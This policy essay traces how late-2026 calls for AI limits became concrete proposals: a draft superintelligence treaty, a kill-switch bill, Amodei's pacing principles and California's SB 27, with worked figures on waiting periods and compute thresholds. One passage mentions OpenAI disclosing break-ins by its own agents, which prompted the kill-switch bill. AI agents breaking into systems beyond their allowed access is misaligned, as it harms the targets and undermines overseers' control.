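The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026. At the start of December, governments had not reached one or agreed on a list of what it would prohibit. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea the same day.

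That principle is even more general than the call, whose organisers gave ten examples of possible prohibitions. Burnham's proposal could eventually lead a group of willing states to start negotiations, as the organisers had suggested, but so far it is only one government asking others to agree.

Specific proposals already existed before the call. The scientists who met in Beijing had published five red lines in March 2024, 18 months earlier, and Bengio supported both texts. The EU has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, since February 2025. But the organisers of the call had not endorsed any list, so no government had to accept or reject a specific red line.

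In August 2025, a month before the call, the United Nations General Assembly set up an annual dialogue for governments to discuss AI governance, but the dialogue has no mandate to negotiate bans.

### A superintelligence ban as a treaty and as a bill

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its draft treaty in November 2025, weeks after the Statement on Superintelligence. A detailed treaty takes longer than that to write, so the institute must have started before the statement appeared.

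The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, so developers can tell before they start whether a run is allowed. Scher and his colleagues at the institute set the upper limit at 10^24 operations to keep developers far enough from superintelligence that nobody builds it by accident. They don't claim that a model just above the limit would be superintelligent.

Nate Soares, the institute's president, signed the statement, and his institute has a detailed plan for a ban. Tegmark, whose organisation published the statement, had a different plan in mind, with safety standards like those for new drugs. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, but neither plan has a comparable list of supporters.

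On 23 September 2026, 11 months after the statement, Bernie Sanders presented a US Senate bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The statement's signatories had asked for a ban only until there was scientific consensus and public support for lifting it. Some of them presumably signed because of those conditions and might well oppose the bill. Dean Ball's prediction that a ban could take forms its supporters hadn't chosen seems to have been right.

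### What followed "Pacing the Frontier"?

Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that *Pacing the Frontier* didn't specify any interventions. He suggested starting with transparency, better monitoring, more expertise inside government and stricter enforcement of chip export limits, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported the day after the letter appeared.

On 23 July 2026, five days before the letter, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a specific proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill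 switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.

OpenAI had disclosed the break-ins by its agents only two days before, and Baeza Garcia (2026) presented the bill as a response to them in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Lieu later also linked the bill to the letter, according to The Next Web. But the signatories hadn't asked for a kill switch. A switch stops one company's model in an emergency, whereas pacing means controlling how fast the whole industry advances. Frazier (2026) argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

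Eight days after the letter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo works, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of ability are developed in a country or worldwide. The group's earlier plan had begun with international coordination, but this paper suggests that the United States could start alone and expand the rules later. The group thought this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less advanced. It had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative.

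The White House preferred voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That month the US government also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Jason Green-Lowe had listed an international crisis hotline among his "orphaned" policies a year earlier, so at least one of them now has government support. A hotline helps governments talk after an incident, but it isn't a tool for slowing development.

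### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, proposed more specific measures in stages. According to The Next Web, he had already suggested an agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could test frontier models and halt dangerous releases. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping the limits on chip exports.

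His legislative plan followed on 30 November, four months after the employees' letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described in detail:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
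- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a training run, an internal use or a release if the risk was unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety work.
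- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help to develop later models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI's capabilities advance across the industry.

Most of this is far more specific than the letter. The last principle is the exception, although it comes closest to what the signatories wanted. Amodei also ruled out a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, had signed the letter partly to keep open the option of an indefinite ban.

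Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of the plan. It now works with embedded evaluators, and it delayed the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. But its waiting period is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggested for the law. He could reasonably answer that a longer wait would put Anthropic at a disadvantage until its rivals had to wait too.

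### How much would a waiting period slow AI development?

Suppose a lab needs 120 days to develop its next model with the AI tools it already has, and its newest model would make the work s times as fast. With no wait, the next model takes 120/s days. With a wait of W days, the lab works at the old speed for W days and then finishes the rest at the new speed, so the total is

W + (120 − W)/s.

| How much the newest model speeds up the work | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
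|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 49 days | 80 days | 100 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

The rule slows development only a little when the newest model is modestly helpful, and much more when AI begins to sharply accelerate its own development, which is roughly what a speed limit on self-improvement should do. Anthropic's 14 days would make little difference in the first row, and even in the last row the lab would have a new model in under four weeks.

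The calculation covers only one generation of models. If later models become fast enough to do all the work within 60 days, a lab could use its second-newest model and finish before the wait on the newest one ended. The plan would then need a longer wait or a separate limit on computing power. The wait also applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by training a series of slightly better models.

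State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California in December 2026, deals with both problems. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would count the waiting period from the developer's last change to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so even a small update would restart the wait. The company could still sell access to the model and use it for safety work. A second rule would cap the share of its computing power that the company uses for frontier research. Both rules would take effect on 1 April 2027.

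The people at the AI Futures Project went from tentative ideas to supporting a bill, SB 27, in about four months. They had also advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, so they aren't neutral judges of the bill. SB 27 is a state bill, while the employees had asked the federal government to support an international effort.

### Is it "regulatory capture"?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. He argued that assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells only one family of models. He also argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

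Safety advocates often reply, as VandeHei and Allen reported, that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a reason to regulate small developers, but advocates who give it concede that those developers might have to pay for the regulation.

Lawmakers can instead exempt small companies. SB 27 would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, so almost no start-up would be covered. But an exemption this wide also leaves out most of the small models that safety advocates worry about, so lawmakers can't fully satisfy both sides.

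Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as capture. A company that wanted rules for its own benefit would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect companies that comply from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

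But Anthropic might benefit from the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead, but it could also shrink it, since a waiting period delays the use of the best model most. We can't tell which effect would be larger, but Karpf's conclusion that the industry should not set its own pace doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

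### Did support shrink as the plans became more detailed?

| Letter | More detailed text | Who wrote it | Did signatories back it? | What followed in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Policy brief after 3 weeks | The organisers | Unclear | Similar measures in the EU and, briefly, the United States |
| A Right to Warn | SB 53, law after 16 months | California legislators | At least two backed its predecessor | SB 53 |
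| Global Call for AI Red Lines | No agreed list after 14 months | Left to scientists and diplomats | Nothing to back yet | No agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Draft treaty within weeks, Senate bill after 11 months | A research institute, US senators | The institute's president signed the statement | Nothing adopted |
| Pacing the Frontier | First proposals after 8 days, Amodei's plan after 4 months | Outside researchers, one signatory | One wrote his own plan | Voluntary accord, steps towards a hotline with China |

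Each detailed plan has far fewer named supporters than the letter before it. That is weak evidence that support shrank, because the letters' signatories were not asked to sign the plans. A better test is to track what the same people do as proposals become more specific.

The leaders of the AI companies agreed on a general direction but not on a law. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's September essay. When Amodei published his legislative plan in November, the others issued their own statements within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans, with labs proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's principle. They weren't rejecting Amodei's plan, and someone could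 support all three ideas.

Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they or their companies split over a specific bill a year later. When California considered SB 1047, Bengio and Hinton supported it and Altman's company, OpenAI, opposed it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

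Lawmakers can also gain support by changing a bill's details without making it vague. SB 1047 lost some powerful supporters because of its details, but at least one of them, Anthropic, endorsed SB 53, which was narrower but still contained specific duties, definitions and penalties. This case therefore only partly supports the coalition explanation.

The threshold itself is a good example of how much depends on the consequences. Several texts use the number of operations in training to decide which models or companies to regulate:

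| Text | Operations | What applies above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | 10^24 | Training is forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing and incident reports |
| SB 27 | 10^25, plus $1 billion in research spending | Waiting period and cap on research computing |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety disclosures and whistleblower protection |
| Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10^26 | Reports to the government |

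The treaty's limit on computing power is a hundredth of SB 53's, even though exceeding it brings by far the harshest consequence. So people can agree to measure computing power but disagree greatly about what the measure should be for. A letter that called for "a limit on computing power" would have left most of that disagreement unresolved.

### A draft, an organisation or an incident?

Turning a call into a plan takes less time when a draft already exists. The Future of Life Institute could expand the list in its letter, Wiener had SB 1047 to work from, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had presumably been working on its treaty for months. But the Beijing scientists' list didn't help meet the red lines deadline, because nobody with the power to negotiate took up the list.

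The incident at OpenAI drew attention to Rep. Ted Lieu's bill within two days but didn't get it passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu was still hoping for a vote before the new Congress in January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. This fits John Kingdon's distinction between problems that officials notice and proposals they are about to decide on.

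Having someone responsible for the details seems to matter most. After the governor vetoed a first bill, the same legislator came back with SB 53, and advocacy groups stayed involved. One of them, the Secure AI Project, is now sponsoring SB 27. The red lines call had capable organisers, but they deliberately left the central decision to others. These are only a few cases, and California's Democratic majority also made a state law easier to pass than a federal law or a treaty.

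Faisal reported that disputes among several congressional committees over which should lead were holding up a frontier AI law more than disagreement about whether to act. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a single select committee on AI. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have outlined a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Green-Lowe's group had concluded that a new regulator would have to be in that department.

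The Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even a detailed bill would then need many Republican votes to become law.
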